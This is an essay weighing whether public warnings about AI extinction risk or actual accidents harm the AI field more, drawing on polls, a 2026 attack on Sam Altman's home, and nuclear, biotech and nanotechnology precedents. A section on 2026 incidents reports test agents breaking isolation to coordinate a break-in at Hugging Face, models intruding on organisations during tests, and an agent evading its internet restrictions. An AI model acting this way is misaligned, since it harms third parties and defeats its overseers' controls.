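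According to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026), Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and blamed the political backlash on a "conspiracy" by China. This explanation suited him, since he had just rejected calls to slow AI development. But having an interest in the matter doesn't make these critics wrong, and researchers can measure how warnings affect the public.

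### Do people believe the warnings?

An older complaint was that the warnings waste the public's attention. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, found that experts disliked the stories people usually hear about AI, many of which they traced to science fiction. One said that the books of Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark contain wonderful stories that make catastrophe easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. The experts feared that talk of superintelligence would distract people from the problems of existing AI. If they were right, warnings would make people worry less about the AI products they already use.

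Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans, the second included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third included 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions presenting AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

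The headlines about catastrophe did make people more worried about catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised the average rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or six to seven per cent of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, the third experiment found a rise of 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The capability question was also muddled, because it asked how likely AI was to cause something or to be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and asked separately about likelihood and impact in the later ones.

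The experiments showed no consistent sign that warnings about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI was more likely to cause harms such as misinformation and job losses than to cause extinction. The first experiment gave some support to Huang's view, because the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the rise was only 0.12 and was not significant after the correction. Warnings may make people slightly more afraid of AI in general, but these experiments don't establish that they do.

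The best defence of Huang is that everybody in the control group had already lived through the publicity of 2023. The experiments measured the effect of reading five more headlines, and a decade of hearing Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton on the news could have had a much larger effect. Nobody can test that by experiment now, because few people have never heard such a warning.

A longer warning probably has a larger effect. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after the hour-long event, which included counterarguments and questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly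 bad and permanent, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

That is a modest change for an hour of argument, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer at all. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. But people who choose to attend a lecture on human extinction are unusual, and their estimates already averaged about 50 per cent beforehand. There was no control group, the speaker was one of the two authors, and some listeners may have felt pressure to agree with him. The survey shows that a warning can persuade an interested audience, at least in the short term.

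Other audiences resist warnings, especially from company executives. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI. In the first round (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026), participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second round used the story of the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July, and it was much more persuasive. Engagious credits the story, but it had also changed other parts of the script, and it doesn't report the number of participants. If executives' warnings did not convince conservatives, they are a poor explanation for conservatives' dislike of AI.

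### Does fear of extinction become dislike of AI?

In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to a YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite. Agreeing with the statement is easy, though, and is little evidence of how the voters felt about AI in their own lives. In an early American survey by Rethink Priorities, people reported worrying about AI only a little and rarely picked it as a top threat to human existence. Many more supported regulating AI than opposed it.

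Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment also measured people's feelings towards AI and their support for AI policies, but the main article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact. The Harvard survey had no question about whether people liked AI or trusted the companies. Neither study, then, reports how much an extinction warning affects dislike of AI, which is the figure Huang would need.

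The closest evidence comes from *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, which compared American attitudes towards AI science and scientists with attitudes towards climate science and science in general. People were more negative about AI, and their strongest concern was unintended consequences, which is similar to the concern raised in warnings about AI risk. Views did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more people had begun to use AI. The study notes that news coverage has focused increasingly on AI's dangers, but it does not establish whether the coverage caused the attitudes. People could also worry about unintended consequences without having heard of superintelligence, for example from reading about a teenager who came to harm after using a chatbot.

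People mean different things when they say they dislike AI. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which most participants were optimistic about AI and disagreed with extreme negative statements about it. Lonelier and more neurotic participants viewed AI less favourably. These results are hard to reconcile with Pew's 17 per cent, but a person can reject the claim that AI is a disaster and still doubt that it will do the country much good over twenty years.

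### What people say they dislike

Most of the concerns people raise about AI involve their own lives. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69 per cent worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll the same year found that 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

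*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), the source of these figures, also reports that around 60 per cent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. So about as many people say they worry about loss of control as about jobs, though a difference appears when they have to choose.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method produces a ranking and prevents people from calling every message very important. Jobs came first, children were also near the top, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked higher among people aged 18 to 24, but still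 only fourth.

The researchers think extinction came last partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine dangers that nobody has experienced. The test shows only that extinction was less compelling than the other five subjects, and a message about extinction may still frighten people. The researchers are also campaigners looking for the most useful message, but they take existential risk seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to skew the test against it.

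Internet searches followed a similar pattern. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout the publicity of 2023, which included the open letter calling for a pause and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Many people could have read a warning without looking anything up, so the low numbers don't show that nobody heard the warnings, but they do show that extinction didn't hold the public's attention as the suicides did.

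Futurism lists other grievances that have nothing to do with superintelligence: air pollution from a Memphis data centre owned by Musk's company xAI, training on copyrighted work, scams, disinformation, and breakdowns among some heavy chatbot users. It also says it is "impossible to untangle" AI's poor image from its leaders' talk of human extinction. The two may be inseparable in any one person's opinion, but researchers can still compare groups and dates.

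### How much the warnings can explain

The dates don't fit well with the theory that warnings turned the public against AI. Earlier surveys reviewed in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* consistently found more Americans concerned than excited about AI, though many were equally both. In August 2023, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82 per cent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Pew had already published its 17 per cent figure when Lehane spoke in April 2026. Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* describes a sharp increase in alarm that summer, with the Hugging Face attack, a letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slowdown. These events may have increased hostility, but they can't have caused opinions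 that people already held. Because the attack and the loudest warnings so far came within a few months of each other, polls from the autumn of 2026 can't easily separate their effects.

Attitudes also differ between countries. A 2025 Eurobarometer summary reported that over 60 per cent of Europeans viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively. Europeans had heard plenty of warnings, including Stephen Hawking's to the BBC and newspaper coverage of the extinction statement. Trippenbach and colleagues note that workers in Europe generally have stronger legal protection than those in America. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that people judge AI partly by what an employer could do to them with it.

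The warnings could still affect opinion indirectly. If the head of a company says that its product might kill everyone but keeps building it, a listener who doubts the danger may still conclude that the company is reckless or lying. In the five-country survey, 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did. The survey didn't measure how much of that distrust came from warnings, and people in poorer households, who were also more pessimistic about AI, tend to distrust institutions generally.

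Warnings about job losses are more likely than warnings about extinction to have turned the public against AI. Statements by AI leaders and academic studies have made job losses more prominent, and losing jobs is among people's top fears about AI. Atkinson also complained about predictions of mass unemployment, and this part of his case has held up better than the part about extinction. But direct experience could also explain the fear, since someone whose employer mentions AI when announcing layoffs can worry about their job without hearing a forecast from Amodei.

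So the warnings have probably made people somewhat more afraid of extinction, and may have added a little to a hostility towards AI that comes mainly from other sources. The effect could be larger, since Hoes and Gilardi do not report their results on feelings towards AI in their main article, and nobody can say what the polls would look like without ten years of warnings. Huang and Lehane offer no evidence of a larger effect. If they are wrong about the cause, silencing the doomers would not make people like AI much more. Better advertising might not help either. When Engagious tested an optimistic script, both liberals and conservatives doubted its claims about health, food production and the economy, and did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem.

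### Votes and data centres

People who dislike AI have not stopped using it, but some of their representatives now want to restrict it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat like Ocasio-Cortez, called the proposal "idiocy", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Data centres are a natural target for a backlash because local people can object to them at meetings, and households may notice higher electricity bills even if they have no opinion about superintelligence.

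A moratorium would hurt AI companies whatever its supporters' motives, so it is the sort of outcome Atkinson feared. But a campaign that wins votes with electricity bills doesn't need voters to believe the risk claim. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in March that state lawmakers were eager to act because of children, jobs and privacy. Participants in the first Engagious round supported all six policies they heard about, including a mandatory off switch and government testing, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

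Some people who support the warnings want public pressure for rules on the most capable systems, but the current pressure is about other things and may produce laws that do little about losing control. Partly for this reason, Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, in the hope that public demand for rules on everyday harms will also lead to rules on catastrophic ones. If campaigners follow this advice, people who fear extinction will cause some of the hostility to AI by talking about these other harms.

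### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that talk about the end of the world is making such attacks more likely.

The evidence about the suspect's motive comes mainly from his own words. Before the attack, he told reporters for the podcast *The Last Invention* that he believed AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". Abrams also describes a manifesto with the names of AI leaders to kill and an account of how AI would destroy humanity. If this is accurate, fear of extinction was at least part of his motive, and it links the risk claim to a hostile act more directly than anything in the polls. Abrams writes that this mindset led the suspect to attack, but cites no court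 finding for it. Abrams also doesn't say which warnings the suspect had heard, or what else might have driven him to violence.

Abrams argues that people who think the end is near will take greater risks and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. The examples include the Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombing campaign against modern technology lasted nearly twenty years. Abrams also mentions the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and accepted violence as a way to stop it. Abrams doesn't say that any of the six died because of AI.

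These examples include only violent people, so they can't show how often apocalyptic beliefs lead to violence. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times, and almost none of them attack anyone. Kaczynski hated industrial society as a whole and turned to violence without any warning about superintelligence. These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it, because a message that reaches hundreds of millions of people can be harmless to nearly all of them and still move a few to violence.

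Abrams calls it "absolutely necessary" for AI leaders to be transparent about risks and advises basing the discussion on "facts and not fear". The article approvingly quotes Amodei's call for a sober and pragmatic approach. A scientist who thinks extinction is likely would still have a terrifying conclusion to report after following this advice, or Atkinson's advice about tone. Such a scientist can add that violence is wrong and would also fail, because hurting a company's chief executive leaves its engineers and models in place, as well as those of its competitors.

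## Do warnings or accidents harm a technology more?

Both talk of catastrophe and actual failures can turn people against a technology, and Russell and Tegmark thought failures were the likelier threat to AI. They argued against Robert Atkinson in 2015 that research might slow down if AI systems went out of control on a small scale and shook public confidence. In their view, the people Atkinson accused of endangering the field were protecting it, because safety research would make such failures rarer.

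Their own example, the Flash Crash of 2010, gives their argument little support. American regulators responded with new rules for halting trading, and AI research grew quickly in the following years. But a stock market plunge that lasted minutes is a weak test of how much accidents harm a technology, since other technologies have had much worse ones.

Warnings and accidents can both harm a field, so evidence for one prediction isn't necessarily evidence against the other. But the two predictions lead to opposite advice for a researcher who notices a danger. Atkinson wanted researchers in that position to choose words that would not frighten anyone, while Russell and Tegmark wanted them to speak early enough for somebody to fix the problem.

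### Russell's nuclear figures

In 2019 Russell used nuclear power as an example of how accidents can harm a technology. He wrote that Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 had severely reduced the industry's growth. Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990, and Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland announced plans to follow. He added that from 1991 to 2010 the world's annual net new capacity was about a tenth of its level immediately before Chernobyl.

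The figure is right, or nearly right. According to the data behind Earth Policy Institute's *Plan B 4.0*, world nuclear capacity rose from 170 gigawatts in 1982 to 250 in 1985, or about 27 a year. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor.) From 1990 to 2008, when the data end, it rose from 328 to 372, or about 2.4 a year, which is 9 per cent of the earlier rate.

But Russell compared the later period with the industry's fastest years. In the second half of the 1970s the world added about 13 gigawatts a year, and later growth was about a fifth of that. Capacity also lags years behind decisions to build. It grew by 26 gigawatts in the year of Chernobyl and by 21 the year after, because builders were finishing reactors they had already begun.

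Construction starts are a better guide to what people were deciding. *L'énergétique nucléaire* (1987), by Char and Csik for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), counts 40 reactor starts in 1975, 15 in 1977 and 13 in 1985, excluding projects later cancelled or suspended. Starts between 1981 and 1985 averaged about 13 gigawatts a year. Even without the Chernobyl accident, if starts had continued at that pace and no old plant had closed, annual growth in nuclear capacity would have fallen to about half its peak. It fell to a tenth, so the accident may well explain much of the further drop, but not the drop to half.

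### Cost, demand and early opposition

Char and Csik blamed the earlier slowdown partly on the oil price rises of the 1970s. These made governments more interested in reactors at first, but they also raised construction costs and slowed economic growth, so countries needed less new electricity than planners had forecast. The first commercial plants had faults that took time and money to fix, and safety rules became stricter.

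American utilities were giving up on reactors well before the Three Mile Island accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that utilities made about 40 per cent of their cancellations before 1979. They placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, then slowed to about 3 per cent. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 per cent spare capacity, but from 1974 they had at least 27 per cent. Interest rates reached about 20 per cent around 1980, which was very hard on utilities because they borrow for years before a new reactor produces any power to sell. Some builders had begun work with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

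Koomey and Hultman accept that the safety rules written after the Three Mile Island accident raised costs and caused delays at plants already under construction. They doubt that utilities would have ordered many new plants without the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) made the same argument after Fukushima in *Three Mile Island*. However, about 60 per cent of the cancellations came in 1979 or later, and the accident may have contributed to those.

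Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree, arguing that Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear energy, halted the growth of the American fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. The claim about the fleet is hard to reconcile with the dates of reactor orders. The claim about physics is closer to what AI researchers fear, since it implies that one company's accident could damage a whole science.

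Opposition to nuclear power also predates the accidents, which supports Atkinson's side. On 5 November 1978, nearly five months before Three Mile Island, 50.47 per cent of Austrian voters rejected a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf that was ready to run, according to Haus der Geschichte Österreich, a museum of the country's recent history. The vote was not only about safety, because the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and the main opposition party suddenly turned against nuclear power. Still, Austrians rejected the plant, which never ran, before any nuclear power station had had a serious accident.

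Warnings from insiders also seem to have hurt nuclear power. Koomey and Hultman say the American industry lost credibility when three former General Electric nuclear engineers joined anti-nuclear organisations, and after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. The industry had assured the public that an accident like Three Mile Island couldn't happen in the United States, so when it did, those assurances looked worthless.

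Cost and fear also can't be neatly separated as causes of nuclear power's decline. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger pro-environmental attitudes and policies, while coal plants did not. This suggests that local opponents made reactors more expensive, in which case opposition caused some of the decline that economists attribute to cost. The opponents were responding to what might go wrong, so the finding partly supports the worry about warnings.

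### How an accident helps a technology's rivals

Accidents change people's minds. In Gallup polls, American support for nuclear energy fell from 62 per cent in 2010, the year before Fukushima, to 44 per cent in 2016. But in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), Makarin, Qian and Wang argue that the nuclear industry's competitors turned fear after Chernobyl into policy.

A study of 34 countries that had built reactors found that the yearly growth in the number of operating reactors fell sharply after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, mostly in democracies. It also found that in the United States, the fossil fuel industry's campaign contributions increased, and that these contributions were associated with more votes against nuclear power in Congress only after the accident. Newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain,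 members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, but no more likely to talk about other kinds of public safety.

The paper is preliminary, and its count of operating reactors has the same delay as Russell's capacity figures. The American total stopped rising soon after Chernobyl, but it would have stopped around then anyway, since utilities had placed no orders since 1978. The evidence about votes and speeches doesn't have this weakness. The coal industry also lobbied against nuclear power throughout the 1960s, yet utilities kept ordering reactors, which is some evidence that hostile campaigns are less effective before there has been an accident.

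Char and Csik expected the effects of Chernobyl to fade, arguing that common sense always tends to prevail in the end. They cited the IAEA's estimate that the world would have 480 to 600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, but at the end of that year the IAEA counted 351. They were industry insiders looking at good operating statistics a year after the disaster, and they badly underestimated a slowdown that was already under way.

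### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes, such as genes for antibiotic resistance, might escape from a laboratory and spread. They could not cite any accident, but their colleagues largely complied.

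About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They recommended that most of the work resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and that scientists continue to postpone the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976.

Some of what Atkinson would later predict did happen. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months. In 1977 members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the research. But none of the bills became law, and Cambridge let the work resume under local rules. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several more times over the next few years, as researchers found no unusual hazard.

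Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and American regulators approved human insulin made with its methods in 1982. James Watson, another signatory, came to see the alarm as a mistake, and some laboratories lost time. Nevertheless, the public warning from leading biologists led to rules that loosened as the evidence improved, and an industry grew out of their field. However, the biologists could offer the public concrete precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, and could check their fears by experiment, whereas nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent machine would escape.

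### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European consumers had reason to distrust official assurances about food before most of them had heard of genetically modified crops. In March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, British ministers admitted that the cattle disease BSE had probably infected people. American shipments of modified soya arrived in Europe later that year, and environmental groups and newspapers campaigned against them. In 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai told a British television audience that modified potatoes had harmed his laboratory rats. Reviewers for the Royal Society judged his work flawed, but by then the claim was widely known.

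The European Union approved no new genetically modified products between October 1998 and May 2004, though it never passed a law to stop approvals. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The Union adopted such rules in 2003. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel concluded in 2006 that the Union had unduly delayed approvals.

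Research suffered too. Field trials in Europe became much rarer after the late 1990s. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina because so many Europeans did not accept the technology. The AI100 panel feared that bad rules would similarly send research to other countries.

No approved genetically modified crop had caused a confirmed case of harm to human health, so the warnings harmed the technology without an accident involving it. But an accident in ordinary farming, BSE, had destroyed people's trust in the officials who now vouched for the new crops. Shoppers also had little to gain from the first modified crops, which mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects.

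### Nanotechnology

The dispute over nanotechnology is the most like the one over AI. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea of tiny machines that build things atom by atom, and warned that self-copying ones might consume everything around them, a scenario known as "grey goo". In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could all copy themselves out of control, and that people should give up some kinds of research altogether. He was therefore warning about intelligent machines as well, fourteen years before Bostrom's book.

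President Clinton had proposed a National Nanotechnology Initiative three months earlier. The federal government spent about $464 million on it in 2001 and more than twice that a year by 2005.

In December 2003, Chemical & Engineering News published an exchange between Drexler and Richard Smalley, who had shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry. Smalley argued that Drexler's machines were impossible and added, "You and people around you have scared our children." That same week President Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. Legislators had heard the frightening predictions but still approved the money, and in the same law they commissioned a study of responsible development that would cover self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI.

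Drexler complained in 2004 that the leaders of nanotechnology had pushed his ideas out of the field because they feared that public concern about the dangers would interfere with their funding. He had a stake in the dispute, but the government did spend very little on the atom-by-atom manufacturing he proposed. If he was right, fear of a backlash harmed that research more than any backlash did.

| Technology | Who warned | Accidents in the technology | Rules | Money and research |
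|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Environmental groups, rival industries, some engineers | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Stricter safety rules, and phase-outs in some countries | Construction slumped, partly before the accidents |
| Recombinant DNA | Leading researchers | None of the kind they feared | NIH guidelines, relaxed from 1978 | Both grew |
| Modified crops in Europe | Campaigners and a few scientists | No confirmed harm to health | No approvals from 1998 to 2004, then labelling and tracing | Field trials declined and a large company moved its headquarters |
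| Nanotechnology | Drexler and Joy | None of the kind they feared | A study of responsible development | Public funding more than doubled in four years |

Genetically modified crops in Europe clearly support the worry about warnings. Recombinant DNA and nanotechnology count against it. Nuclear power supports both sides, though outside Austria the accidents seem to have done more harm than the early opposition. Four cases can't establish a general rule, especially since people remember the technologies that had famous disputes. The cases still suggest that warnings do the most damage when the public already distrusts the people in charge and sees little benefit for itself. The scientists in these cases who warned about their own work and proposed precautions did not ruin it.

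By that standard, AI is in an awkward position. Many people use it and benefit from it, unlike the shoppers who saw no advantage in modified soya. But the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey found that more people doubt than believe that AI developers have the public's interests and safety in mind.

### The incidents of 2026

AI has now had accidents of its own, and they resemble the local failures of control that Russell and Tegmark described. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into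 three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident.

Companies then paused some of their training, which warnings alone had not achieved. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent got past the restrictions on its internet access during training. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also dropped its plan to release a new model in October. The open letter of March 2023 had asked every laboratory to stop for six months, and no leading company stopped because of it. The comparison isn't quite fair to the letter, though, because the pauses of 2026 were short and each company chose its own.

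In February 2026, Russell said he believed the heads of the main AI companies all wanted to "disarm" but could not do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). It was therefore surprising that OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work that summer without waiting for the other. An incident may give a chief executive a reason for stopping work that investors accept, at least for a few weeks.

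On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it develops AI, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. The essay was a warning, but Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models weeks earlier.

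### What governments and investors did next

Some official reactions can be matched to a cause. An accident, the Hugging Face break-in, led Senator Josh Hawley to open an inquiry into OpenAI in September. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an investigation of the whole industry. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the disclosure can't have started it. Other reactions had mixed causes. President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September, after both the incidents and Amodei's essay, and Trump had publicly rejected the idea of slowing down.

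Investment in AI did not dry up in the months after either the accidents or the warnings. Nvidia confirmed on 3 September that it was buying Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, for nearly $13 billion. At the end of the month Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation far above its March one, though Altman's postponement of OpenAI's share sale was a real setback. The continued investment is only slightly reassuring, because Char and Csik were very wrong about nuclear power a year after Chernobyl.

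The best evidence on public opinion is still the Engagious focus groups, though it is only suggestive. The groups responded better to the story of the break-in than to executives' worries. This fits what happened at the companies, which signed general statements for years and then stopped work in response to specific failures.

The effects of warnings and accidents are hard to separate beyond this point, because each changes the effect of the other. Without a decade of warnings about machines escaping human control, journalists might have treated the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary security failure, much as they treated the Flash Crash as a problem with stock trading. Amodei's essay would have been easier to dismiss as speculation or advertising if the attack hadn't happened. A cleaner test would need a country where people heard about the incidents but hardly any of the warnings, or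 a serious accident at a company that had always said there was nothing to fear.

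## Did objectors think the warnings false, or harmful?

Someone who objects to a warning about AI may think that the risk claim is false, that it is too early to act on, or that making it does harm. People often confuse these objections, but they need different answers. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam may burst. One colleague may think the dam is sound, and another may agree that it is weakening but expect it to stand for a century. The mayor may privately believe the engineer but wish the engineer had kept quiet, because people will panic and house prices will fall. Inspecting the dam could settle the engineers' disagreement, but it would not address the mayor's concern about the effects of the warning.

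The worry that warnings about AI risk would lead to an AI winter, hasty laws or public hostility is a complaint that the warnings are harmful. The AI researchers who became famous for dismissing the warnings argued mainly about how soon the danger might arrive.

### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

In early 2015 Andrew Ng of Baidu gave the best-known reply to the warnings. He told Splinter, for *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said people might settle Mars in hundreds of years, and overcrowding might then kill some of them, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". AI might also turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but he did not yet know how to do anything useful about it.

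Ng's reason was technical. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the parallel texts in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human learning must work differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas. When the reporter asked whether sentient AI might exist in 40 years, he did not really answer.

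He was partly right that new ideas were needed, since the design behind today's language models dates from 2017. But more data and computing power achieved more than his example suggested. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports that the panel for the latest AI100 survey credited the main advances of the past five years to using ever more of both.

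In these years Ng objected that the warnings came too early. He repeated the Mars comparison in March 2016, and *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he admitted robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. In January 2017 he told The Ringer, in *Talking AI Disruption With the Man Who Built Google's Brain* (2017), that he was glad to be asked about jobs, "a real issue, and not the specter of evil AI killer robots". Here he was also complaining, mildly, that attention was misplaced. He did not make his much stronger charge, that large companies were exploiting the fear of extinction, until 2023.

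Stuart Russell answered the Mars remark by comparing AI risk to an asteroid. If astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because the right time to start depends on how long the preparations take. He also thought the Mars comparison was misleading, since companies were spending heavily on more capable AI, while nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move humanity there without considering what people would breathe.

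The asteroid comparison is a good reply to the claim that distant dangers can wait, but a weaker reply to Ng's point about productive work. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path and engineers could start designing something to deflect it, but in 2015 nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would be like, so nobody could be sure which research would help. Russell would say that the first job was to find that out.

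### Brooks and the AI100 panel

In November 2014, a few weeks after Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, Rodney Brooks published a post telling readers to relax, which Robohub reprinted as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by a company he co-founded, does not know that people exist and treats them like any other obstacle, and that machine learning could label a picture of a cat without grasping what a cat is. With spectacular luck, he wrote, AI would have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years.

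Up to this point, Brooks's argument is about time. At the end, he called worrying about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" and "an immense waste of time". He was criticizing the warnings themselves, and didn't predict that they would cost anyone funding or lead to a bad law.

Brooks had little basis for saying that human-level AI would most likely take centuries, because by his own account nobody knows when it will come. His evidence for that was an analysis of 95 predictions made since 1950, in which experts had done no better than anyone else. He was also attacking the idea of a machine that wants to harm people, but the usual case for AI risk requires only a capable machine with a badly chosen goal.

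Brooks and Oren Etzioni were on the 17-member panel that wrote the first AI100 report in 2016. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) contains a much stronger claim, that no race of superhuman robots is "on the horizon or probably even possible". The second half of that phrase means that the danger is probably imaginary, not just distant. The panel was studying life in a typical North American city up to 2030, which could tell its members something about the near future but hardly anything about what is possible.

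Russell took the sentence to mean that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, and complained that the panel gave no arguments or evidence. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing they had always known there would never be a cure. The panel may have meant something narrower. The sentence begins by mentioning films, and someone who doubts that a race of robots will ever exist can still expect software to surpass people. But many readers would naturally have taken it as Russell did.

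Brooks, one of the 17 authors, thought superhuman AI was very far off but not impossible. In an essay in his series on the future of robotics, he wrote that "of course this is possible in principle" and that he would never have started working on AI otherwise, though perhaps people were not clever enough to manage it. A joint statement is poor evidence of what each signatory believes, as the open letter of January 2015 had already shown on the other side of the debate.

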